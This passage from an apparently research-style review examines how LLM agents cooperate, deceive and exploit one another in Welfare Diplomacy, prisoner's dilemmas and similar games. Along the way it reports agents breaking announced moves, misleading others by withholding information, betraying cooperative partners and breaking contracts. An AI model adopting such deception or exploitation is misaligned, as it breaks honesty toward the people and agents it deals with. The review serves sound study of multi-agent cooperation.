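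The wording pushes in the same direction. The welfare prompt defines the points as "how much your power has invested in the welfare of its citizens." It says players with strong, peaceful alliances might do well to "actively disband some of your militaries to accumulate more WP," though it warns that they will need some forces to enforce agreements and defend themselves. The prompt also calls the variant "very unlike typical games," which could lead a model to set aside what it has learned about how people usually play Diplomacy.

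The agents picked up this language. In Fall 1903 of one game, Italy and Turkey sent everyone nearly identical messages about their shared commitment to peace and "the welfare of our citizens." The language model that summarized old messages also received the welfare rules, and its summaries kept repeating the players' commitment to peace and welfare. The wording could therefore influence what the agents remembered as well as how they read the rules.

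The prompts for both games gave the number of years remaining and suggested demilitarizing a location as an example of a deal, so neither feature alone can explain the difference.

Mukobi and colleagues tested variations of the welfare prompt. One option in their code removes the advice about disbanding. Another renames the variant "Oppression Diplomacy" and describes the points as an investment in oppressing and controlling citizens, but keeps the arithmetic the same. This is a good way to separate the effect of the wording from that of the payoffs, but the researchers ran the full set of variations only on Claude Instant 1.2, whose welfare was already too close to zero to fall much.

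Some variations raised that model's welfare, perhaps because a shorter prompt confused the model less, but welfare never reached the level of random play. When the researchers tried some of the variations on stronger models, including GPT-4, welfare stayed the same or fell. They did not try the welfare language in a standard game, which would have shown whether it makes agents more peaceful when peace earns no points.

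### The same payoffs in different words

Studies of simpler games show that wording can have a large effect even when the payoffs stay the same. *Strategies of cooperation and defection in five large language models* (Pal, Mallela and colleagues, 2026) used the prisoner's dilemma, which has the same structure as the example of two neighboring powers and their pact. Each player gets 3 points if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, that player gets 5 and the other gets 0. The prompt called the two actions L and R and defined a player's reward as its total points over several rounds.

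The researchers asked each model 50 times what it would do in the first round, and 50 times after each possible result of the previous round. Four of the five models always cooperated in the first round, and Gemini 2.5 Pro did so 41 times. All five always cooperated after a round in which both players had cooperated.

Pal and colleagues then added one sentence to the prompt. When the sentence was "Maximize your own number of points," Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro switched to defecting almost all the time, even though the original prompt already stated that points were their reward. When it was "Maximize your points, keep in mind the other's welfare," all five models cooperated in the first round and readily resumed cooperating after a conflict.

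The Welfare Diplomacy prompt instructs each player to maximize its own points. It also refers to welfare, though only that of the player's own citizens. These cues could have opposite effects on a model, so the wording as a whole did not necessarily make GPT-4 more peaceful.

Stating the payoffs as numbers can also change what models do. *GT-HARMBENCH* (Cobben, Huang and colleagues, 2026) contains 1,535 scenarios drawn from a catalogue of AI risks, each with the structure of a simple two-player game. In one scenario, two rival states decide whether to limit autonomous weapons. The basic version describes the outcomes in words, and a second version adds a numerical payoff for each.

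Across 14 models, the share of choices that maximized the players' combined payoff fell by 10.6 percentage points when the researchers added the payoff numbers, and the share that matched a Nash equilibrium rose by 7.7 points. The equilibrium figure covers only the prisoner's dilemma and Chicken, a game in which each player wants the other to back down but both do worst if neither does. When the researchers removed the story and left only the payoffs, the models defected, which is the equilibrium choice, in 91.2% of prisoner's dilemmas.

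The averages hide large differences between models. Adding numbers to the story cut welfare-maximizing choices by 15 to 30 points in the GPT-5 family and a few other models, hardly changed them in Claude 4.5 Sonnet or GPT-4o, and increased them in Grok 4.1 Fast. The numbers may also have made the scenarios look more like textbook exercises, so the result does not show that models become more selfish simply because they understand the incentives better.

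In Diplomacy, the welfare prompt shows every player's points each turn, while the standard prompt shows only centers and units. If GPT-4 responded to numbers as the GPT-5 models later did, the visible scores might have made it more calculating, while the mentions of citizens made it more considerate. More calculation would not necessarily lead to more war, because disarming can be in a player's own interest under the welfare rule.

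Experiments should test the advice in the prompt separately from the scoring rule. In *Competition and Cooperation of LLM Agents in Games*, Yao, Chen and Zhang (2026) had agents running on Google's Gemini Pro bid for shares of a resource. An agent that bids more gets a larger share but must pay its bid. In the two-player example, each agent earns 0.50 in the Nash equilibrium, where both bid 0.5. If both bid 0.1, they still split the resource equally, but each earns 0.90.

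Agents prompted to maximize their profit in the current round ended up at the equilibrium, while those prompted to maximize their total over many rounds changed their actions slowly and cautiously. The researchers then explained in the prompt that everyone gains when all the players lower their bids, and suggested that agents signal cooperation with a low bid, match low bids and punish high ones. With this advice, the agents came close to the best joint outcome. The payoff formula was the same throughout, so a researcher who had seen only the last prompt might have credited the game's rules with a strategy that the prompt supplied.

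### Stakes and the last round

Payoffs also affect cooperation, at least for some models. In another experiment, Pal and colleagues fixed the reward for mutual cooperation at 10 points each and varied how much a player gained by defecting, from 0 to 10. As this gain grew, GPT-5 cooperated less, and it almost always defected when the gain was very large. Claude Sonnet 4 used the same forgiving strategy until the gain reached 10, when mutual defection earned as many points as mutual cooperation.

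The researchers also varied the chance that the game would end after each round, from 1% to 50%. A higher chance means fewer expected future rounds, which weakens the threat of retaliation. As the chance rose, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5 cooperated less in some situations, but Claude Sonnet 4's behavior did not change.

Llama 3.3 70B changed its strategy when the prompt mentioned a stopping probability. With a prompt that said only that there would be "several rounds," Llama sometimes cooperated with a player that had just exploited it. When the prompt gave a probability, Llama cooperated only if both players had cooperated in the previous round, whether the probability was 1% or 50%. Llama was therefore responding to the mention of a probability, not its size. Comparing only a game with no stated end and a game with a 50% chance of ending would not have shown which of the two caused the change.

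When players know which round is last, they can defect in it without facing retaliation. Pal and colleagues had the five models play one another and copies of themselves. When the prompt said the game would last at least ten rounds, every model cooperated throughout. When it said exactly ten, GPT-5 defected only in the last round and the other four models cooperated throughout. Defecting in the last round scores more points whatever the other player does, so those four gave up points by cooperating.

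Yao and colleagues found a more gradual decline. They looked at the agents' written reasoning and their moves, and concluded that the weight an agent puts on other players' payoffs changes roughly as follows when it can see everyone's actions:

θ = (rounds remaining ÷ total rounds) × e^(−λE)

Here θ is the weight on others' payoffs, E is how far another player's action exceeds the cooperative level, and the constant λ sets how strongly the agent reacts. If everyone cooperates in a ten-round game, E is 0 and the weight falls to 0.5 after round 5 and to 0 after round 10. The researchers fitted this simplified formula to one family of models, but it suggests that knowing when a game will end can weaken cooperation well before the last round.

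This matters for Welfare Diplomacy because the timing of disarmament can determine whether an attack benefits the attacker. An agent that keeps the peace until the final year may have judged that it would gain nothing from betrayal, or it may not have thought about the end of the game. GPT-4's peaceful games are consistent with both explanations.

Even the units of the score can affect how often models cooperate. In theory, multiplying every payoff by the same positive number should not change how agents play. *Payoff scaling shapes cooperation in LLM agents across languages* (Han, Huynh et al., 2026) tested this in 10,000 ten-round prisoner's dilemmas, with multipliers from 0.01 to 1,000. All five models' cooperation rates changed with the multiplier. Claude Haiku 4.5's rate ranged only from 37.1% to 45.2%, but Grok 4.20's ranged from 27.4% to 91.0%.

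A sentence about the models' character also sometimes had the opposite of its expected effect. At the two smallest scales, where no payoff was above 1, all five models cooperated more when the prompt included "You are selfish" than when it included "You are cooperative." At larger scales, Claude and Gemini cooperated more when told they were cooperative, but Qwen and Grok still cooperated more when told they were selfish. Han and colleagues do not establish why. The prompt described the payoffs as penalties in a criminal interrogation, so some models may have misidentified the selfish option.

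A comparison of scoring rules in Diplomacy could have the same problem. Under the usual scoring, each player in a seven-way draw scores 1/7, while a player with five centers and no army gets 50 Welfare Points in ten years. If prompts stated these scores without rescaling them, agents might behave differently because one is a fraction and the other a large whole number.

### Do shared goals make agents honest?

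GPT-4 agents misled each other in some of the standard games, while the examples from welfare games contain little clear deceit. Two studies by overlapping groups of researchers suggest that the link between honesty and a scoring rule that lets every player do well is weaker than this difference implies.

In *When Agents Lie* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), groups of five agents played six games of ten rounds each. In every round, each agent wrote a private plan, announced its move to the others and then chose its actual move. The table shows how often agents' actual moves differed from their announced ones in groups where all five ran on the same model.

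| Model | Lowest rate in any game | Highest rate in any game |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.0% | 61.9% |
| GPT-5.2 | 15.3% | 96.7% |
| Llama-4-Maverick | 10.2% | 98.6% |

All three models' honesty varied greatly across the six games, though none ranged all the way from perfect honesty to almost constant deception. Claude always kept its word in a game where everyone's reward depends on the lowest effort in the group, and broke it most often in a game where one player must make a sacrifice or everyone loses. Honesty in one game is therefore poor evidence of honesty in another. But the games differ in their stories and available actions as well as their payoffs, so the study can't show that payoffs caused the differences.

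A broken announcement can also leave everyone better off. In one game, five diners split a bill equally, which tempts each of them to order an expensive meal. Llama agents announced expensive orders and then chose cheap ones, breaking their word 98.4% of the time. They earned 2.99 points each on average, close to the 3.00 a fully cooperative group would earn. GPT-5.2 agents broke their word almost as often but ordered expensive meals, and they earned only 2.00. The two groups would score about the same on a count of broken promises.

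Four of the same researchers then varied the agents' goals more directly. In *What Game-Theoretic Benchmarks Miss*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues placed GPT-5.4 agents in a simulation where they gathered resources and could write to one another freely. The prompts described goals as part of a story and did not mention deception or strategy. Agents with aligned goals were deceptive in 28.65% of their messages, compared with 21.65% for agents with competing goals and 19.31% for groups with mixed goals.

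The competitive agents also wrote less and hoarded resources. Sharing a goal did not make these agents more honest, whether the researchers measured deception per message or per opportunity to communicate. The gap between aligned and competitive agents was much larger when measured per opportunity.

The competitive agents may still have been more calculating. They had about four rounds of planned deception for every round of impulsive deception, while the ratio was roughly reversed for aligned agents. In 61% to 93% of the rounds with planned deception, the agents sent no deceptive message and misled others by withholding information.

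As a hypothetical example, suppose aligned agents write in 90 of 100 rounds and competitive agents in 40. At the rates above, and with one message per round, they would send about 26 and 9 deceptive messages. If the competitive agents also stayed silent to mislead someone in 30 of their other 60 rounds, they would have deceived others in 39 rounds. They would look more honest in a count of messages, even though they deceived others in more rounds than the aligned agents did.

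The study complicates the claim that shared goals bring honesty, but it does not prove the opposite. It used only one model. Fabrication also rose two- to sevenfold in later rounds as the agents' settlement ran out of resources, so scarcity may have made agents with a shared goal exaggerate or invent things. The goals were also written into the prompt, so the experiment changed what agents read about their aims, which is not quite the same as changing a scoring rule.

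Players in the 2023 Diplomacy games could also stay silent, because the prompt stated that messages were optional. A researcher comparing honesty under the two rules should therefore record who stops writing to whom and check what players say against their orders.

Private reasoning may help as well. *Even More Deception* (Fauchard, Carichon and colleagues, 2026) changed one player's goal in Werewolf, a game in which villagers try to identify hidden enemies, without changing that player's role or the rules. When the player cared only about its own survival, its private reasoning was usually easy to tell apart from that of a loyal player, but its public messages revealed little. Its actions could reveal more. In games with the model Qwen, the Doctor, who protects one player each night, protected itself 5.7% of the time as a loyal villager and 38.0% of the time when it cared only about surviving.

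### An experiment with eight versions

A better experiment would vary the payoffs, the wording and the end of the game independently:

- The payoff rule is either solo victory or Welfare Points. A solo victory could be worth 50 points, split equally among the survivors in a draw, so that both rules produce scores of similar size.
- The prompt either calls the score "points" and says no more, or describes it as an investment in the welfare of citizens.
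- Players either know that the game will end after year 10, or know that from year 8 onward there is a one-in-three chance each winter that it will end. Unless someone wins first, the games last ten years on average either way.

These choices give 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 versions, or cells. All eight prompts should explain the rules and the goal in full, show the current scores and leave out advice about disarming. All players should also be free to disband units in winter. Otherwise, something else would again change along with the payoff rule.

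The table shows invented results for the average number of centers players take from one another per game, pooled across games with known and uncertain ends.

| | Neutral wording | Citizens' welfare |
|---|---|---|
| **Solo victory** | 8 | 5 |
| **Welfare Points** | 4 | 1 |

The full table shows that the payoff rule prevents four captures and the wording prevents three. The 2023 comparison is like comparing only the 8 in the top left with the 1 in the bottom right, which might suggest that the welfare rule prevents all seven. If the bottom-right figure were 4 instead of 1, the wording would matter only when a single player can win.

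A model that never thinks ahead to the last year will play the same way whether or not it knows when the game ends. If the researcher finds no difference, the reason may be that the model doesn't plan that far ahead, not that a known end is harmless. Some games with solo victories will also stop early, so it is better to count captures per year than per game.

Running five games in each of the eight cells would take 40 games, or about 120 million tokens at the roughly three million per game that Mukobi and colleagues needed. Every game helps answer all three questions, because the researcher can compare the 20 games under one payoff rule with the 20 under the other, then regroup the same 40 games by wording and again by how they end.

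### How much five games can show

A ten-year game produces hundreds of orders and messages, but they depend on one another, so they are not separate pieces of evidence. One early decision can lead to many hostile turns. If France attacks Germany in 1902, Germany may rearm in the winter, Italy may join in, and all three may fight for years.

Suppose a researcher counts captures in each of the ten years of five games, which makes 50 counts, and the correlation between any two years of the same game is 0.5. By a standard correction, the 50 counts contain about as much information as 50 ÷ (1 + 9 × 0.5), or about nine, independent counts. If the years of a game were perfectly correlated, they would contain only as much as five independent counts. The correlation is hard to estimate from a few games, so the safest choice is to give each game one result and treat the game as the unit of analysis.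 Han and colleagues similarly estimated uncertainty by resampling whole games, because the two agents in a game respond to each other and their rounds are strongly correlated.

The next table gives the smallest effect an experiment would have about an 80% chance of detecting at the 5% significance level. It assumes that the number of captures per game has a standard deviation of three within each cell.

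| Question | Games | Smallest detectable effect |
|---|---|---|
| Do two particular cells differ? | 5 against 5 | About 6 captures |
| Does the payoff rule or the wording matter overall? | 20 against 20 | About 2.7 captures |
| Does the effect of the wording depend on the payoff rule? | 4 groups of 10 | About 5.5 captures |

In the invented example, five games per cell would be enough to detect the seven-capture difference between the standard game and the full welfare version, but not the four-capture difference due to the payoff rule alone if the researcher compared only two cells. The 2023 experiment had a similar limitation, since five games per condition can reveal a large combined effect but not how much each part contributes to it.

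Yes-or-no results, such as whether an alliance lasts to the end, need even more games. Fauchard and colleagues ran 30 games of Werewolf per setting, and a win rate of 70% still had a 95% confidence interval of 52% to 83%. When one player on the village team cared only about survival, the village's win rate fell by 13.75 points on average, but the drop was statistically significant in only a few combinations of model and role. If an alliance survived in all five games of a Diplomacy cell, the same method would give an interval of 57% to 100%.

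Halving the smallest detectable effect takes about four times as many games, or 480 million tokens for the full design. Shorter games would use fewer tokens but could make early disarmament unsafe. A researcher with a small budget would do better to drop the uncertain ending and run ten full-length games in each of the four remaining cells. That would still use 120 million tokens and measure the effects of payoffs and wording about as precisely, and each cell's average would come from twice as many games.

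## Adding a defector: how exploitable the cooperative agents are

In GPT-4's peaceful games, all seven players disarmed and none tested the others. To find out what a defector could gain, Mukobi and colleagues replaced one or two players with exploiters, programs that cooperate until the others have weakened and then invade them. Even a single exploiter profited, and the other players did little to stop it.

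### How the exploiter works

The exploiter switches between two ways of playing. One is the ordinary GPT-4 agent with the welfare prompt. The other is a conquest program that other researchers had trained in 2020 to play standard Diplomacy without messages. They used reinforcement learning, in which a program improves by trial and error, so it had learned to take territory and had no notion of Welfare Points. A fixed rule decides which of the two gives the orders:

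1. The exploiter starts the game as GPT-4, and talks and disarms like everyone else.
2. When the other players have ten or fewer units between them, or three years have passed, whichever comes first, the conquest program takes over.
3. When an exploiter holds more than ten centers, or two years remain, GPT-4 takes over again, disbands units and collects points.

The same model with the same prompt plays every seat during the opening, so the exploiter's early messages give no hint of an attack. The experiment therefore tests whether the other agents respond once the attack has begun, not whether they can spot a liar beforehand.

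The invented figures below show why such an attack can benefit the attacker in a ten-year game. The peaceful power has five centers and no units from 1904 on. For simplicity, the exploiter disbands all its units in one winter.

| Winter | Exploiter's centers | Exploiter's units | Exploiter's points | Points if it had stayed peaceful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1904 | 6 | 5 | 1 | 5 |
| 1905 | 8 | 8 | 0 | 5 |
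| 1906 | 11 | 0 | 11 | 5 |
| 1907 to 1910 | 11 | 0 | 44 | 20 |
| Total | | | 56 | 35 |

The exploiter gives up nine points during the war and later earns back many times that. But it is unarmed from 1906 on. If its victims rebuilt that winter and retook six centers in 1907, it would earn only 20 points in the last four years and finish with 32, three fewer than if it had stayed peaceful. Its profit depends on the victims not fighting back. The same is true in the toy game, where punishment makes early disarmament stable.

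### Measuring the gain

Exploitability is the amount that players can gain by defecting while everyone else plays as usual. Finding the best possible attack is too hard to compute, so the researchers measured what their own exploiter gained. In symbols, the estimate is:

E = max over C in 𝒞 of { min over i in C of [ uᵢ(C exploits) − uᵢ(nobody exploits) ] }

Here C is a set of one or two exploiters, 𝒞 is the list of sets the researchers tried, and uᵢ is player i's score. An exploiter's gain is how much its score exceeds the same power's average in five peaceful games. Each set's value is the smallest gain among its exploiters, and E is the largest value across all the sets.

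With one exploiter, each set has only one gain, so E is the best result. The researchers tried five powers as the exploiter. The scores in this table are invented.

| Exploiter | Score when exploiting | Average in peaceful games | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| England | 36 | 30 | 6 |
| France | 40 | 32 | 8 |
| Germany | 45 | 31 | 14 |
| Italy | 24 | 26 | −2 |
| Turkey | 38 | 33 | 5 |

In this example, exploitability by one defector is Germany's gain of 14 points. The next table shows the same calculation for the five pairs the researchers used, again with invented gains.

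| Exploiters | Gains | Smaller gain |
|---|---|---|
| England and Turkey | 4 and 7 | 4 |
| Italy and Russia | −3 and 9 | −3 |
| England and Austria | 5 and −1 | −1 |
| Germany and Turkey | 6 and 3 | 3 |
| France and Russia | 5 and 12 | 5 |

Exploitability by two defectors is 5 points because only France's gain counts. France and Russia gained 17 points between them, more than Germany gained alone.

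The real results followed this pattern, though they appear in a chart without printed values. Mukobi and colleagues found that a lone exploiter profited, and that the score was lower with two exploiters even though the pair conquered more of the map. The two had to share the captured centers, and the formula counts only the less successful one. They also had no way to work together. The switching rule may have lowered the score further. As the researchers describe it, both exploiters stop conquering as soon as either holds more than ten centers, so the weaker exploiter might have to disarm before finishing its own conquests.

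The formula leaves out the victims' losses, so the lower score does not mean that the group was safer with two attackers. Measuring how much harm a defector does requires reporting those losses separately.

A group's strategies form a Nash equilibrium exactly when its true exploitability by one player is zero. True exploitability cannot be negative, because a player can always keep its usual strategy. An estimate can be negative, like Italy's −2, but that would show only that this exploiter attacked badly. A reliable positive estimate shows that the peaceful arrangement was not an equilibrium. GPT-4's alliances lasted when nobody tried to exploit them, but a member could gain by leaving.

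The exploiters benefited from attacking only because the other agents were peaceful. When all seven players were exploiters, root Nash welfare was lower than when all seven were ordinary GPT-4 agents.

### Germany attacks its neighbors

The researchers describe two games in which exploiters did especially well against GPT-4 agents. In one, the exploiter played Germany. By Spring 1905 it had taken one of England's home centers and built three new units, and England had no units left.

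England did not mention the loss in its private reasoning that spring. It was heartened that all the powers, including Germany, were "prioritizing welfare and upholding non-aggression pacts."

France, whose only unit was in Marseilles, did notice that Germany had expanded into England. It hoped Germany would keep its commitment to peace and decided not to move its unit. It then told Germany, Russia, Italy and finally everyone that the unit would stay in Marseilles, adding in the last message that it had no others. France could have asked Russia for help, since England described Russia in its notes as one of the stronger military powers, but it only thanked Russia for its peaceful cooperation. It also described the game as nearly over, although six of the ten years, including 1905, remained.

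By winter, Germany had taken a home center from France as well and could build three more units. Austria wrote that the aggression was worrying but that Germany did not seem to be a direct threat. Austria disbanded its last unit, calling this "a risk I'm willing to take" given its alliances. It also wanted to stay competitive with France, which had the most points, although the prompt told players to care only about their own total.

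### France and Russia attack together

In the other game, France and Russia were the exploiters. By Fall 1905, French units stood next to Munich, an unoccupied German home center, and Russian units had moved up to Austria's home centers.

Germany wrote that France and Russia were moving aggressively and might be trying to expand. It then ordered all its units to hold to signal peace, reasoning that its alliances would provide enough support if an attack came. France moved into Munich unopposed, and Russia drove an Austrian unit out of Budapest. Germany made no plans with its allies on later turns either.

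That winter, Austria announced it was disbanding its fleet in Trieste and urged the other powers to consider doing the same. It told Russia that the move into Budapest was unexpected but that they could continue to coexist peacefully. It told France that its recent moves had been "a bit aggressive" and asked whether France wanted to discuss something.

A year later, Russia had taken every center Turkey owned. Turkey would earn nothing for the rest of the game, but it wrote that it had "maximized my welfare points by disbanding all of my units." It planned to continue the same strategy and still counted Russia among its allies.

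### Noticing, arming and coordinating

Mukobi and colleagues describe the agents as extremely dovish and credulous. The examples show at least three separate failures, which would need different remedies.

England and Turkey did not notice that they were under attack, or at least did not act as if they were. The prompt showed them who owned each center, but the repeated assurances of peace in the message summaries may have influenced them more. GPT-4 was able to be suspicious in standard games, so its trust in the welfare game may have come from the prompt and the friendly conversation as much as from any inability to recognize danger.

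Germany noticed the threat in the France–Russia game but did not use the units it had. It would have lost no points by moving one into Munich, if one was close enough.

Austria's decision to disband beside an aggressor is harder to judge, because defense loses many points under the welfare rule. Keeping its last unit from the winter of 1905 through the winter of 1910 would have lost Austria six points. If the unit had saved one center from capture in 1906, that center would have earned five points by the end. A unit that protects only one center therefore loses more points than it saves, even when an attack is certain. To be worth keeping, it has to protect several centers, deter the attack or help an ally. Austria did not reason this way, but an agent that did might also have disbanded.

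Nobody coordinated a defense. Germany expected its allies to help but did not ask them, and France's messages to possible allies proposed no joint action. The lack of coordination probably mattered most, because a power with one unit can do little alone, but six powers can rebuild in the same winter.

### How much the experiment proves

The researchers conclude that their models lacked the capability to punish defectors. The two games support this well as a description of what went wrong, but the exploiters were unusually successful in them, so they do not show how often each failure occurred.

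The exploitability scores rest on one game per set of exploiters. The published error bars reflect only the variation among the peaceful games, so they understate the uncertainty, as the researchers acknowledge. Taking the best of several single games also tends to exaggerate the gain from attacking. If attacking made no difference on average, but luck varied each result with a standard deviation of five points, the best of five results would still show an average gain of almost six points.

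The researchers also chose the sets by hand. They wanted every lone exploiter to start with three centers, which explains why they left out Russia but not Austria. They picked pairs that did not border each other because they expected neighboring exploiters to get in each other's way, but two neighbors that could plan together might do much better.

Some of the measured gain may have come from occupying neutral centers, since every model left some unclaimed in peaceful games. For models other than GPT-4, the comparison is also uneven because the exploiter always used GPT-4 in its peaceful phases, while the baseline was the weaker model's own score. Claude Instant earned so little when it played itself that a GPT-4 agent in one of its seats might have scored higher without attacking anyone. Adding a GPT-4 player that never switches to conquest would show how much of the gain came from attacking.

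The attacker was also a program trained for conquest. The researchers first tried prompting a language model to exploit the others, but this worked significantly less well. GPT-4 agents in 2023 were therefore more vulnerable to the trained program than to one another, which limits what the result implies about groups made up only of language models.

In another respect, the test was too easy. The conquest program had learned a different game, the switching rule was simple, and the exploiters never coordinated. A better attacker could gain more, so this exploiter's average gain is a lower bound on true exploitability. The reported scores only roughly estimate that bound because each comes from so few games.

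A more convincing version would run each of the ten sets five times, for a total of 50 games per model tested, or about 150 million tokens at the 2023 rate. The researcher could use some of the runs to find the most profitable set and the others to estimate its gain, so that lucky runs don't inflate the estimate.

### How recent models answer betrayal

No one appears to have published a rerun of the exploiter test with models from 2025 or 2026. Mohammed and colleagues ran their welfare games without an exploiter. Tang and colleagues report no score that measures what a defector gains, but they warn that forgetful agents fall into repetitive strategies, which more adaptive opponents can exploit.

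The repeated prisoner's dilemma provides more evidence, because researchers can record what a model does right after the other player defects. In *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models*, Payne and Alloui-Cros (2025) ran tournaments in which small models from OpenAI and Google played each other and classic strategies such as tit for tat, which copies the opponent's last move. They varied the chance that a match would end after each round. In a final tournament, they added a model from Anthropic and removed most of the classic strategies. The table shows how often each model cooperated right after a round in which it had cooperated and the other player had defected.

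| Tournament | GPT-4o mini | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Claude 3 Haiku |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classic strategies, 10% chance of ending | 15.5% | 3.4% | not tested |
| Classic strategies, 25% chance | 18.5% | 1.7% | not tested |
| Classic strategies, 75% chance | 16.7% | 0% | not tested |
| Mostly language models, 10% chance | 47.3% | 9.1% | 62.6% |

Gemini rarely forgave, while Claude usually did. GPT-4o mini forgave three times as often against other language models as against classic strategies, so a model's response to betrayal may depend heavily on its opponent.

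Forgiveness did not always hurt an agent's results. Players that did well in one phase of a tournament received more copies in the next. In the last tournament, every type began with four copies, and Claude finished with five, Gemini with six and GPT-4o mini with three. The researchers ran each tournament only once, so these small differences could be luck.

GPT-4o mini did worst when matches had a 75% chance of ending after each round. It kept opening with cooperation while Gemini almost always defected, and it was eliminated by the third phase. Payne and Alloui-Cros count five cases in which GPT-4o mini retaliated, but each time the match ended immediately afterward. Retaliating did not protect it because too little time was left for punishment to work. Disarming late in Welfare Diplomacy is dangerous for the same reason.

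Newer models mostly retaliate immediately when the other player defects. Affonso (2026), in *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, tested 25 models in repeated games. The table shows how often five of them cooperated, depending on the other player's last move.

| Model | After cooperation | After defection |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 92.8% | 4.5% |
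| Gemini 3 Flash | 83.6% | 0.3% |
| GPT-4.1 | 72.2% | 1.5% |
| GPT-5 Nano | 2.1% | 1.0% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 14.3% | 22.2% |

Claude, Gemini and GPT-4.1 rewarded cooperation and punished defection. GPT-5 Nano defected whatever the other player did, so its low cooperation rate after a defection is not really retaliation. Llama cooperated more after a defection than after cooperation, which an opponent could learn to exploit.

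These figures cannot be compared directly with those from the earlier tournaments. Affonso counts every round after a defection, including rounds where both players had defected, while the figures from Payne and Alloui-Cros cover only cases where the model itself had cooperated. The opponents also differed. Claude Opus 4.6 faced only fixed strategies, with one trial for each combination of game and opponent.

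Retaliation also offers no protection in the last round. Claude Opus 4.6 cooperated 56.9% of the time in the last of ten rounds, even though the prompt gave the number of rounds. Gemini 3 Pro cooperated more than half the time through round nine and never in round ten. If the two met, Gemini could often exploit Claude's cooperation in the last round.

Recent models may also be better defectors than the prompted exploiter of 2023. In *Evaluating Rational Contracting in Natural Language* (2026), language models acted as customers and suppliers under written contracts. They answered a defection with a defection in at least 89.5% of the relevant games. But as suppliers, Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol broke their contracts with a cooperative customer in up to 42% of games, and doing so earned them more than a reference agent. A preliminary analysis of the models' reasoning classed about 94% of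 customers' defections as deliberate, compared with 56% of suppliers'.

*Tracking Representations in LLM Reasoning Traces for Iterated Games* (2026) follows one such decision sentence by sentence, as a model reasons about a repeated prisoner's dilemma against an opponent that always cooperated. Once the model had concluded that the opponent always cooperated, its probability of defecting rose sharply. In Welfare Diplomacy, a disarmed neighbor that keeps praising peace after losing a center looks much like that opponent.

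### Why retaliation is harder with seven players

A two-player game removes all three difficulties that defeated the GPT-4 agents. The agent can read in the prompt that the other player defected, so it doesn't have to detect the defection itself. Retaliating takes one move and requires no preparation or coordination. It also benefits the agent immediately, whereas a disarmed player in Welfare Diplomacy must wait until winter to build a unit and hope that others do the same.

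Agents in a group can also punish the wrong player. *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (2026) describes a game in which players contribute to a common fund and can then pay to punish one another. The option to punish usually raises contributions among people, but it produced no gain among language models at any size tested. Some models punished the most conspicuous contributor from the first round, before anyone had given them a reason. A 32-billion-parameter model tended to punish low contributors instead.

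Newer models might also be less inclined to disarm. *Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs* (2026) reports 320 games in which four models could go to war or hold back. War broke out in 65% of the basic games and in 81.3% of those with more players. It broke out in 42.5% of games when the players could communicate, and in every game when they knew play would last exactly ten periods. GPT-5 was the most warlike, with war in 96.3% of its games. Welfare Diplomacy has seven players and a known end, but also open communication, so these results do not show how GPT-5 would play it. If GPT-5 kept a large army throughout, an exploiter would probably gain little from it, but GPT-5 would earn few Welfare Points.

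## Making cooperation survive a defector: punishment, contracts and training

A general-sum score lets every player gain from a lasting peace, but it does not enforce one. The 2023 GPT-4 agents barely tried to punish players who exploited them, so their peace held only as long as nobody attacked. Researchers have tested several ways to keep players from gaining by defecting, mostly in games much smaller than Diplomacy, though the main exception is a study that predates Welfare Diplomacy.

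### Contracts and sanctions on the Diplomacy map

In 2022, Kramár and colleagues studied contracts among seven agents playing standard Diplomacy. The agents were neural networks that had learned from records of human games and then by trial and error. They used no language, but any two could agree on a formal contract that limited their orders for the coming turn. A peace contract barred each agent from moving into provinces the other occupied, entering or holding the other's supply centers, or helping anyone else to do so. A more detailed contract fixed every order the two agents would give.

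When contracts were binding, agents that could make them won up to 2.5 times as often as agents that could not. The researchers then let some agents break their contracts. A deviator that chose its best move assuming its partner would keep the contract won two to three times as often as the agents that kept theirs.

As a defense, the researchers built sanctioning agents. After another agent broke a contract, a sanctioning agent spent the rest of the game choosing its orders by this score:

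Score = V_own − α × V_deviator

V is an agent's estimated chance of winning, and the researchers set α to 1. Suppose France has broken a contract with Germany, and Germany is now choosing between two plans. The chances of winning in the table are invented.

| Germany's plan | Germany | France | Other five together | Germany's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expand elsewhere | 18% | 25% | 57% | −7 |
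| Attack France | 14% | 12% | 74% | +2 |

Attacking France to punish it lowers Germany's chance of winning by four percentage points and France's by 13, so if Germany cared only about winning, it would expand elsewhere. The other five powers gain those 17 points between them without doing anything, so each would rather leave the punishing to Germany.

When sanctioning agents outnumbered deviators, the deviators won much less often than the sanctioning agents. Merely refusing to negotiate with a deviator for the rest of the game also helped, but less.

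The researchers then tuned a deviator to do as well as possible against six sanctioning agents. It broke a contract only when it stood to gain a lot immediately and the others were too weak to retaliate effectively. This deviator kept at least 99.7% of its contracts and won only 1% to 2% more often than the sanctioning agents. In the few games where it broke a peace contract, it waited until turn 82 on average, in games that averaged 101 turns. It won 53% of the games in which it broke one.

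Sanctioning was also not quite stable. An agent that sanctions loses reward when others break contracts, so it might stop sanctioning if it keeps learning. *Corrupted by Reasoning* (Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues, 2025) calls this a second-order dilemma. In its experiment, language models contributed to a common pool and chose each round between a group whose members could pay to punish one another and a group without punishment. According to *Formal Mechanisms for Market Stability in Self-Interested Agent Societies* (2026), traditional models kept contributions at 69% to 94%, while models trained to reason at length kept them at 27% to 63% and explicitly reasoned their way toward free-riding.

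### Four mechanisms compared

*CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) used the same games and models throughout and changed only the mechanism that might support cooperation. It tested six models: Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, GPT-4o, Qwen3-30B, and Gemini 3 Flash with and without reasoning. They played four social dilemmas and, as a check, the coordination game Stag Hunt, making more than 50,000 decisions in all. The prompt told each model to maximize its own points.

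The prisoner's dilemma in this study has the same payoffs as the earlier example of two neighboring powers: 2 points each for peace, 1 each for war, and 3 and 0 if only one attacks. It can illustrate all four mechanisms:

- Under repetition, the same players meet again with a probability of 80% after each round. If a partner would respond to an attack by attacking for the rest of the game, attacking now is worth 7 points on average and keeping the peace is worth 10.
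- Under reputation, players meet a new partner each round and see how that partner treated others. A fuller version also shows how those others had behaved.
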